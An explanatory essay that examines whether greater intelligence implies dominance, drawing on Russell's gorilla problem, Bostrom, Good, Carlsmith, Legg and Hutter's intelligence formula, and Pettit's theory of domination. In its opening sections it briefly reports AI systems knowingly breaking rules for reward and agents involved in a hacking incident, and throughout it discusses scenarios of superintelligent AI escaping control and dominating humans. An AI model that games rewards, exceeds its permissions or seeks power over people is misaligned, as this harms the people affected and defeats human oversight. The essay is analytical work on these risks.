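# Does greater intelligence imply dominance over less intelligent agents?

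## The question and the argument behind it

The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep control of their own affairs in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named the problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He explains that about ten million years ago, ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the line leading to modern humans (Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces the passage). Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their species, Russell writes, has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He does not want humans to end up in the same position relative to machines.

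Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, attributed the dominant position of humans to their "cleverer brains", since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. He inferred that if machines became more intelligent than humans, the fate of humans would depend on what the machines did, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. Many warnings about advanced AI rest on this inference. It takes a general rule from one case and applies it to machines, so it depends on whether greater intelligence in general brings dominance, meaning lasting power over another agent that the other cannot undo.

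Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, including people, robots, companies, nations and even thermostats. An AI system is one or more computer programs that together do work people would need to think to do. Engineers increasingly build these systems as agents that take in information and act on it to pursue a goal. A superintelligence would be a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. No such system exists. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that one might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs or field mice.

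Alignment is the match between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals people meant to give it. It can fail because designers specify the wrong objective. It can also fail when training rewards the right behaviour, because many different goals can produce that behaviour, and designers may not discover which one the system learned until it meets a situation that training didn't cover. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of trouble in systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Their evidence includes a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

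### The argument, step by step

Russell's own short version has three parts. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; therefore, Russell concludes, humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. A good deal happens between those parts. Written out, the argument looks like this:

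1. Some AI systems will be much more intelligent than humans.
2. Greater intelligence brings greater power to get results.
3. A large enough lead in that power brings power over others.
4. The more intelligent agent will use its power over others.
5. So such AI systems will dominate humans.

The move from (2) to (3) is easy to miss because "power" has two meanings. Power to get results is the ability to bring about what one wants, such as a cure, a bridge or a won game of chess. Power over someone is the ability to determine what that person does or what happens to them. A hermit who can grow food, build a house and set a broken leg has a lot of power to get results but no power over anyone. The first kind of power leads to the second only if the two sides meet, their goals conflict, and one side's lead is large enough that resistance fails. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve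 one's objectives whatever others want or do. On that definition the stronger agent prevails in every conflict, so (3) needs hardly any argument. But (2) becomes harder to defend, because intelligence would have to bring this very demanding kind of power.

Premise (4) links being able to dominate with actually dominating. It is needed unless unused power already counts as domination, which is a matter of definition. The premise does not require malice. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark about someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. Russell likewise thinks the machine need not become conscious or invent ambitions. In his account, it is enough that people give a highly competent machine a badly stated objective.

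The argument needs every step to hold, so moderate doubts about the steps add up. Someone who accepts (1) outright and gives (2), (3) and (4) an 80 per cent chance each, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the conclusion only about 51 per cent. That is still alarming, but it is far from certainty, even for someone who finds every step plausible.

How much the argument has to prove depends on what "imply" means. On one reading, dominance follows from intelligence by definition, as being unmarried follows from being a bachelor. Premise (2) is very nearly true by definition if intelligence means success in pursuing goals, which is the notion AI researchers settled on, according to Russell. In this sense, a machine is more intelligent the better its choices can be expected to serve its objectives. Premises (3) and (4) are not true by definition, since there is no contradiction in a brilliant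 agent that never meets anyone, or that meets its neighbours and leaves them alone.

"Imply" can also refer to a causal tendency, as when we say that smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. The claim would then be that greater intelligence raises an agent's chances of ending up in control, other things being equal. A stupid king with a clever minister does not refute that. The important questions are how strong the tendency is, whether it grows or levels off as the gap in intelligence widens, and how large an advantage in numbers, weapons or a head start would outweigh it.

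Another claim is that dominance is inevitable once the lead in intelligence is large enough, whatever the less intelligent side does beforehand. A single counterexample would refute this claim, but only if it involved a large enough gap. Nobody has observed humans dealing with an agent as far above them in intelligence as they are above gorillas, so the evidence for and against the claim has to come from smaller gaps or from other species.

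The strongest proponents of the argument are less committed to inevitability than their tone suggests. Russell calls loss of control almost inevitable, but he is speaking of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He proposes instead to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, which assumes that intelligence alone doesn't settle who has control. Bostrom notes that humans, unlike gorillas, "get to make the first move". Rendall and colleagues compare people who expect to control a superintelligence determined to thwart them to small children who expect to control an adult. Yet they also write that none of their scenarios is a foregone conclusion, and they cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar that found no basis for extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large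 risk to human existence or that they pose none. Together, these positions come close to inevitability only if the superintelligence is set on getting its way, which is the question addressed in (4).

The conclusion does not imply that humans would be inferior, though people sometimes read it that way. It is about who controls whom, and a kidnapper controls a hostage without the hostage's life counting for any less. Inferiority would require a moral premise, for instance that beings with less intelligence or less power matter less, and the list contains no such premise. Humans could also be humbled without losing control, as Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, suggested. In a passage Russell quotes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Turing imagined that people might keep machines that think better than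 they do in a subservient position, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, humans as a species should feel "greatly humbled".

### From Turing to the present

Turing stated the conclusion in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He wrote that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip the "feeble powers" of humans, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Russell says Turing presented this in a lecture to a learned society in Manchester. But Jack Copeland, who introduces the published text, says it was on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in that city, so the idea may have reached ordinary listeners before it reached most scientists.

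I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for premise (1). Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea to 1959, when Good observed that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. Good developed the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, that machine could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

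Good opens his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected it to be the last invention people would need to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Bostrom). In effect, he accepted (1), saw what it might lead to, and left (4) open.

According to Bostrom, most of the founders of AI research expected machines to match humans within a couple of decades but gave almost no thought to what would happen when machines went further. His book *Superintelligence* revived the argument and added an account of how humans came to dominate. Bostrom writes that fairly small changes in brain size and organisation let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations, which led to better technology, larger populations and more ideas. This account attributes human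 dominance partly to culture and population size, as well as to cleverer brains.

Russell's *Human Compatible* named the problem and attributed it to the way engineers specify objectives rather than to the machines themselves. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing advocates of halting the work, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title sums up the inevitability reading. Rendall and colleagues cite the book on the limits of human foresight, suggesting that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may resemble gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their own paper applies the argument to international relations. They argue that a state that controlled a superintelligence might become the first to rule the world, and that the superintelligence might rule instead if it escaped the state's control.

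### The doubters, and what AI systems can do now

Russell's article on experts who see no cause for worry quotes several of the best-known doubters, but he chose the quotations to rebut them.

Most of them aim at (4). Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, holds that stories of robots deposing their masters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind today's systems, sees no reason for machines to have a self-preservation instinct unless people build one in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that humans had set, yet fail to understand that it was causing those humans problems. Russell answers that the program might understand this and have no reason to stop.

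James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, questions the middle step of the argument. He argues that nuclear powers could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics of rapid change add that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything. If these objections hold, a large advantage in intelligence might produce a much smaller practical advantage.

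Others doubt (1), or doubt that it is worth discussing yet. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees are probably better than people at remembering strings of digits, but that this has not helped them. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, once compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion in a 2025 article that Rendall and colleagues consider one of the strongest critiques of the idea. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI when Russell wrote, attributed the alarm to the fear that every new technology provokes. That may explain why some people believe the argument, but it does not address any of the premises.

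Kelly's point about dimensions fits the AI systems of autumn 2026 fairly well, since they are far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others. Machines passed the best humans at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2017. More recently, they have advanced in areas that bear directly on power. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited by Rendall and colleagues, report that AI systems are more persuasive than human experts. AI agents that write code now play a crucial part in building the next AI systems, which some people consider the first stage of Good's intelligence explosion. But Rendall and colleagues also report extensive evidence that a clever adversary can manipulate even the most advanced systems, and they warn that AI short of superintelligence may overlook things people grasp by intuition. They consider current measurements of AI ability imprecise and often off target,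 so this comparison with people is rough.

Experts also disagree about how near the general case is. A few writers maintain that AI already matches human intelligence in all areas. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, respondents estimated that AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have since come down quickly, and that many people now expect this within a decade. If (1) is true and machines much more intelligent than any person will eventually exist, the remaining dispute is about (2), (3) and (4).

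## What intelligence, power and domination mean

Premise (2) is that greater intelligence brings greater power to get results. This is close to a truism if "intelligence" means the ability to reach one's goals across a wide range of situations (goal-achieving intelligence). It is a bold claim about the world if "intelligence" means the ability to learn, reason and solve abstract problems, as measured by intelligence tests (reasoning ability). An argument that switches from one meaning to the other does not support its conclusion.

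### Intelligence as reaching goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned the broad definition into a formula meant to measure people, dogs, robots and chess programs on one scale. IQ scores can't do this because they rank people against other people, and a machine might fall far outside the human range. Legg and Hutter started with what experts' informal definitions of human intelligence have in common, which is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined each part of that phrase precisely.

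In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and what earns a reward differs between environments. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether they will show no heads, one or two. A correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, one head is the best guess because it comes up half the time, while none and two each come up a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps track of the results will notice and switch to a better guess.

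The formula for an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in view of the same history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
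- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- E is the set of all environments that meet the limit on reward and whose probabilities a computer could work out.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

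The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. When a test asks how the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, the answer marked correct is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58.

A toy case with two players and three environments shows how the sum works. All three environments are versions of the coin game, and V is the share of rounds a player wins. The stubborn player always guesses one head, while the counting player guesses whichever result has come up most often. In two of the environments, each coin lands on one particular side nine times in ten. The complexities are arbitrary and far smaller than those of any real environment.

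| Environment | K | Weight | V, stubborn player | V, counting player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Coins biased towards heads | 2 | 1/4 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Coins biased towards tails | 3 | 1/8 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The stubborn player scores 0.25 + 0.045 + 0.0225, or about 0.32. The counting player scores 0.24 + 0.195 + 0.0975, or about 0.53, so the counting player is more intelligent. But if the coins on the table are fair, the stubborn player wins more of them, because the counting player wastes a few early rounds on other guesses.

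This reversal matters for premise (2) because an agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over the whole column, while its power to get results depends on the one row it is in. That row includes its money, allies and legal standing. Two people with identical minds have the same Υ, but their prospects are very different if one is heir to a fortune and the other is in prison.

Legg and Hutter separate intelligence from success. They imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins a note only by saying yes, so any sensible player soon says yes every time, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who failed to notice the pattern might say no and live. Yes is still the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. Legg and Hutter also rank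 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as less intelligent than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Deep Blue would still easily beat that program at chess.

The weights make the score an even poorer guide to power. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much as a dozen typed characters, can add at most 2^(−100) to the total, which is less than one part in 10^30. The world of armies, banks and elections presumably takes more bits than that, so an agent could fail completely there and lose almost nothing from its score. Legg and Hutter argue that a very high score requires reasonable performance in many complex environments, which makes success in this one more likely but doesn't guarantee it. V(π, μ) also doesn't measure who would win if two agents met and wanted incompatible things, unless the environment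 contains the rival.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. This matters because the weights can decide which of two agents counts as more intelligent. In the coin game, the stubborn player would score higher if the fair coins had more than thirty times the weight of the two biased pairs together. Nobody can calculate K exactly in general, so the formula is a definition, not a usable test. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a human would score, but they suspect the score may not be very high, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

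### Reasoning ability and Patel's dilemma

The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern test of reasoning ability in 1905. It consisted of thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and its results predicted how well children would do at school. John Raven later designed puzzles that need hardly any language or general knowledge, in which the person picks the shape that continues a sequence. Legg and Hutter report that the standard tests all measure roughly the same thing. A person's results stay fairly stable over time and predict success in mentally demanding pursuits. But Raven's puzzles don't involve winning allies or getting a law through parliament, so we need evidence, not just a definition, to find out whether people who are good at them also gain power.

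In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a problem with defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. When he offered someone this definition, they replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the point and adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He considers such people clever, but they aren't what anyone has in mind when they imagine a superintelligence. The definition also makes it trivially true that intelligent people get their way.

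Patel's alternative is to define intelligence as something like skill with abstract concepts and mentally rotating shapes. The claim that intelligence brings power then has some content, but looks doubtful because physicists do not run the world. He suggests that extreme power may correlate even more weakly with this kind of intelligence than with height.

The Stalin example is a good objection to judging intelligence by actual results, but not to Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores an agent across all environments. Stalin reached his goals in one environment, the Soviet Communist Party and the state it ruled. We can learn little from his career there about his total score, which would also cover environments where he is a village schoolteacher or a clerk in someone else's ministry. A dictator does get results in many domains at once, but he gets them by giving orders that people follow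 because of his position.

So goal-achieving intelligence and power are different concepts. But this answer to Patel weakens the argument about AI, because premise (2) now holds by definition only on average, over a range of situations most of which will never arise. Applied to a particular AI system in the actual world, premise (2) is a prediction.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give the wrong impression because their designers isolated strategic reasoning from everything else. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, yet having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore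 expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone. People could still end up with very little power if firms that needed no people won every market.

One reply is that political skill is also a form of intelligence. Judging whom to trust, sensing what a crowd wants to hear and knowing when to frighten a rival all take thought, even if no IQ test measures them, and a machine might learn them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argues that an AI with the right training data could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and could run as thousands of cooperating copies. Patel agrees that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he doubts that current training will produce them, because it aims at valuable tasks like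 coding and so builds abilities only loosely related to power. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion results suggest that AI systems are learning at least one politically useful skill anyway.

This reply avoids the dilemma by replacing reasoning ability with a wider set of mental skills, which researchers can test without first checking who ended up in charge. The claim that such skills lead to power is then neither empty nor plainly false. However, authority itself is not a skill. Skill may help someone win an office, but the office depends on laws and on other people's willingness to obey, and both can change while the officeholder's mind stays the same.

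In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use two terms where others write of intelligence: capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. A system can become more capable without becoming more powerful, since people decide what to connect it to and what to let it do. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are external, so the system could not overcome them by improving its own technical design.

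The guide likewise attributes human ability more to people's mastery of their tools than to their biology. Someone from the prehistoric savannah could not predict an election, but a modern team with polls, training and computers can make a decent attempt. AI is one of those tools, so better AI often makes people more capable too. The guide also considers superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

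Their distinction identifies a step that is easy to miss when we speak only of "intelligence", but it doesn't settle how large the step is. A capable system might be good at gaining access, either by persuading the people who control it or by breaking in. Its capability would then overcome some of the external limits. Others, such as the time it takes to build a factory, would be harder to overcome.

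### Power to and power over

An imaginary case helps distinguish the different kinds of power. Suppose an AI system can overrule any decision anyone makes, from a court's verdict to a family's choice of where to live, and nobody can switch it off or alter it. It has never overruled anyone and never will. The system need not be intelligent, since a fairly stupid program would fit this description if it held every password and nobody could take them back.

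The AI certainly has power to get results, or power to for short. If it wanted a verdict overturned, it could overturn it.

"Power over" is a relation between agents. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, starts from a definition associated with the political scientist Robert Dahl, in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. She might make his life go better or worse, change his options, or influence what he believes and wants. In Lazar's example, Alice wants corporate secrets that Bob would rather keep. She could threaten to have his arm broken, hack his computer so that his emails reach her automatically, or show him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society. Even honest persuasion counts as power over someone, which is one reason Lazar does not regard such power as bad in itself.

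He measures power by its degree (how large and reliable the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and its concentration (how many people one agent has power over). The AI that could overrule everyone ranks highest on all three. A system that could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one voter, yet it might decide a close election.

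A machine may be only the instrument of whoever runs it, and so hold no power itself. By Lazar's rough test, a system holds power if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is free of any other agent's effective control. If it only follows rules that its makers wrote, the power belongs to them. He thinks chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. If the AI in the imaginary case really could do otherwise, it also passes the test, and it has power over everyone without exercising it.

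Wentworth's *Three Notions of “Power”* divides the subject differently, using three people as examples. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received gifts and submission from foreign envoys, but often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. His immense authority didn't get him good terms in these exchanges. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. He presumably became very rich, but he commanded hardly anyone. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox, some twenty years before Edward Jenner made the method famous. Louis XV of France, who had both authority and money, died of smallpox that same year.

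Wentworth calls their three kinds of power dominance, bargaining power and getting what you want. Bargaining power can be measured on a single scale because money buys many different things, but the ability to get what you want can't, because knowing how to prevent smallpox doesn't help you prove a theorem. "More power" in premise (2) is therefore ambiguous. Intelligence seems to lead most directly to Jesty's kind of power, the ability to find out what works, which didn't give Jesty control over other people.

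Wentworth uses "dominance" to mean something close to dominance rank, the order in which animals give way to one another in contests. Observers infer this order from who backs down. It tends to be consistent, so if Bob gives way to Alice and Carol gives way to Bob, Carol will usually give way to Alice. Wentworth guesses that dominance rank evolved as a simple way for animals to avoid damaging fights, and that more capable agents would rely on it much less. A commenter, tailcalled, argues instead that the important part of dominance is the credible threat, and expects intelligent agents to keep using threats because defence, law and taxes depend on them. Wentworth replies that even an enforcer with a monopoly on violence could protect property and contracts and otherwise let people deal with one another as they pleased, without any ranking among them.

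They are partly talking about different things, and neither has evidence about agents more intelligent than humans. Wentworth may be right that such agents would not need ranks. But an enforcer that nobody could remove would have lasting power over everyone else, even if it gave very few orders. In the argument about AI, dominance means that kind of power.

An idle AI that never overrules anyone has no dominance rank, because rank depends on who backs down in a contest and the AI has never been in one. It has made no bargains, but it gets what it wants if it wants to leave people alone. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) also bases domination on what an agent does: one agent dominates another by steering the other's choices towards its own ends and reducing the other to an instrument. One of its examples is the deliberate spread of misinformation in a political campaign. The idle AI steers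 nobody, so it does not dominate anyone in this sense either.

### Domination without interference

Philip Pettit, the philosopher most closely associated with the modern republican theory of freedom, defines domination as a standing capacity to interfere with someone who has no effective way to check it, whether or not anyone uses that capacity. In a conversation published by Persuasion, he describes a Roman example of a slave whose master is kind, gentle and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does more or less as he likes, but the Romans still considered him unfree, simply because he had a master. "Domination" comes from *dominus*, the Latin for master, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers often treat slavery as the most obvious case of domination.

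By this standard the AI that could overrule everyone dominates everyone, and its perfect record makes no difference.

*Digital Domination* (2025) offers one explanation of how a capacity nobody uses could take away someone's freedom. A slave who expects his master to step in if displeased will adjust his behaviour to suit the master, so the master controls him without doing anything. People who knew about the AI might likewise avoid decisions they thought it would dislike. But this explanation depends on their knowing. If the AI kept its abilities secret, nobody would adjust anything, and Pettit's theory would still count them as dominated, because they could live as they chose only for as long as the AI allowed it. Some readers will find that convincing, and others will think the theory no longer describes anything that matters to the people concerned.

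Critics such as the philosopher Ian Carter defend the older view that freedom is the absence of interference. The mere ability to interfere seems to be everywhere, since almost any strong stranger could knock a smaller person down. Pettit can answer that the law and the police keep the stranger in check, but nothing restrains the master. The critics care whether the AI will interfere, and the imaginary case stipulates that it won't. With a real system, people would have to find out what it was disposed to do. If they couldn't, or couldn't act on what they found, even the critics would have reason to worry.

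Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence with a limited role in government, and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the responsible institution by restricting its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that such reforms don't address the source of the domination when it comes from the capability gap between the system and the people dealing with it. A formal right to override the system would offer little protection if people could not use it in practice.

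A capability gap alone isn't enough for domination. Rost's system already holds public authority, so it has a way to interfere. A system with the same abilities but no connection to the outside world would dominate nobody unless it could create one. Rost also points out that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to contest a decision when one side is vastly more capable.

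With those reservations, Pettit's account removes one step from the argument about AI. If an AI system has power over people that they cannot check, it already dominates them, and premise (4), that it will use its power, is unnecessary. The system doesn't need to want control or even be aware of having it, but it does need to be an agent of some sort. A volcano can destroy a village without dominating anyone, because it makes no choices. An AI system with kind goals would still dominate people, as the kindly master dominates his slave, unless they could inspect and correct its goals and so check its power.

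In accounts that define domination by behaviour, the AI dominates others only if it makes them give way or steers them, so the argument still needs a reason why the AI would do either.

In the argument about AI, dominance means power over others, which is an ability, so it falls on Pettit's side of this divide. An AI system could have this power over people who never suffered from it. But most of the warnings predict that people would suffer. Bostrom and Russell chose the gorilla because humans have harmed it, not merely because they could. Anyone who predicts harm, and not just dependence on a machine's goodwill, still needs premise (4).

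## What human control over other animals shows

The gorilla is also the main evidence for premise (3), that a large enough lead in the power to get results brings power over others. Humans are already more intelligent than gorillas and already control them. Many writers use chimpanzees because they are more closely related to humans, but the reasoning is the same.

### The comparison as an argument

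Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because of a difference in intelligence, not in physical strength. On this argument, if chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to build humans, they should have been careful about it, and people should likewise be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves.

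This conclusion is advice. Someone can be careful with matches without expecting the house to burn down. To predict that AI systems would dominate people, the analogy has to establish four things:

1. Humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees.
2. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees.
3. The gap in intelligence is the main reason for that control.
4. Much more intelligent AI systems would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, in every respect that matters for control.

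Hardly anyone disputes the claim about intelligence. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly excludes success in achieving objectives, so his version of the claim isn't true by definition.

The claim about control is mostly true. People can clear a forest, fence it off or put its chimpanzees in a zoo, and chimpanzees can't do anything similar to people. But Carlsmith points out that this control has limits. People may decide whether the forest stays standing, but they don't run the daily lives of the animals in it.

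The causal claim is open to doubt, and Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees don't control leopards either, and leopards sometimes eat them. Greater intelligence evidently isn't enough on its own to give one species control over another.

The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* concludes from such cases that the pattern among animals looks more like a divide, in which humans win against every other species, than a general rule that the smarter animal wins. A similar divide might separate people from future AI systems, but the essay treats this as an open question and finds no good reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident of it.

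Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, is more dismissive. He describes the difference in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees as a step from zero to one, which in an important sense cannot happen again. His first example is symbolic language, which a species can acquire once and after that can only improve. This is a good reason not to expect that particular step to happen again, but it doesn't rule out a different kind of step, such as the arrival of minds that can copy themselves exactly. We can infer very little from one known divide about how many others there are.

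### Brains, culture and numbers

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman objects that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he attributes this to cultural evolution, not to any rise in innate intelligence. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of the surge in power that began with the Industrial Revolution.

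The dates support his argument. Humans with skeletons much like those of people today appeared at least 200,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and the Industrial Revolution about 250 years ago, so people lived without farms for about 94 per cent of their history and without factories for nearly all of it. If innate intelligence stayed roughly the same throughout, it cannot explain why human power rose when it did. It may still explain why humans gained that power and chimpanzees, who had just as much time, did not.

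Chapman probably underrates early humans. Long before farming, people cooked with fire, hunted animals much larger than themselves and crossed the sea to Australia, while chimpanzees stayed in tropical Africa. But these people may have had very little power over chimpanzees, which is what the analogy is meant to explain.

The evolutionary anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fuller case for culture in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Part of his evidence comes from stories of nineteenth-century European and American explorers who died of hunger, thirst, exposure or disease in places where hunter-gatherers had lived for thousands of years. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers*, a teaching page from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, summarises these stories.

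Robert Burke and William Wills, who set out from Melbourne in 1860 to cross Australia, are a famous example. On the way back they ran short of food and ate nardoo, a clover-like plant. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains that nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down thiamine, a vitamin people need. The local Yandruwandha people regularly ate nardoo prepared in a way that eliminated the enzyme, and they gave some to the explorers. Burke and Wills ate the plants raw, developed beriberi from the lack of thiamine, and died. In September 1861 a relief party found their companion John King alive and living with the Yandruwandha.

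There is no reason to think the Yandruwandha were better at abstract reasoning than Burke and Wills. They had a recipe for preparing the plant, and nobody can tell that a plant contains a harmful enzyme just by looking at it. Carlsmith accepts in a note the general point that a single human with no help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Human control over other animals also depends on numbers. *Why humans run the world* (Zeldman, 2015) reprints a passage in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that humans control the world because only they can cooperate flexibly in large numbers. Bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, so a hive cannot reorganise its social system to meet a new threat. Chimpanzees are more flexible, but they cooperate only with small numbers of individuals they know well. There are also far more humans, about eight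 billion compared with at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that culture needs minds capable of learning it and passing it on. A chimpanzee raised among the Yandruwandha would presumably never have learned to prepare nardoo and taught the method to its young. Intelligence might then have made humans powerful indirectly, by enabling them to accumulate knowledge. AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster. Carlsmith notes that people can duplicate artificial systems far more easily than brains, and can more easily transfer information between them. A copy of a trained AI system has everything the original learned as soon as it starts running, whereas a medical student needs years to learn what her teacher knows.

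This is a good reply, but it involves a large concession, because it replaces the picture of one superior mind that gets its way by thinking with a comparison of two populations, each with its own knowledge, tools and organisation. Carlsmith more or less agrees. He writes that the human actors that matter most are groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations, and that warnings about building more intelligent agents might mislead people on this point. He adds that AI systems could also form groups and use technology, and that a corporation staffed entirely by machines would not be constrained by human abilities and values, as ordinary corporations are.

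The reply also points out that chimpanzees could never use human culture, whereas AI systems learn largely from what people have written, and people can read, test and use much of what AI systems discover. People and AI systems would therefore start with nearly the same knowledge. For people to end up where chimpanzees are now, either AI systems would have to get far ahead and make discoveries that people couldn't follow, or people would have to lose access to those discoveries. Either could happen, but the history of chimpanzees doesn't show how likely it is, because they never shared a culture with humans.

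### Chimpanzees did not design humans

Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them. Humans arose through evolution, and chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer that process.

People can shape animals' behaviour through breeding without understanding genetics, as shepherds did when they produced reliable sheepdogs by choosing which dogs to breed. But a shepherd can easily tell when a dog is doing its job badly, and dogs don't behave well during a test so that they can act differently afterwards. People have no experience of breeding or building an agent more intelligent than themselves.

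Control over a process also doesn't guarantee control over its result. Carlsmith leaves open whether people will have enough control to get what they want, and he finds the analogies between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left the most descendants, yet many of those descendants use contraception because they care about other things. Engineers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and this selection can likewise leave the system with goals they didn't intend.

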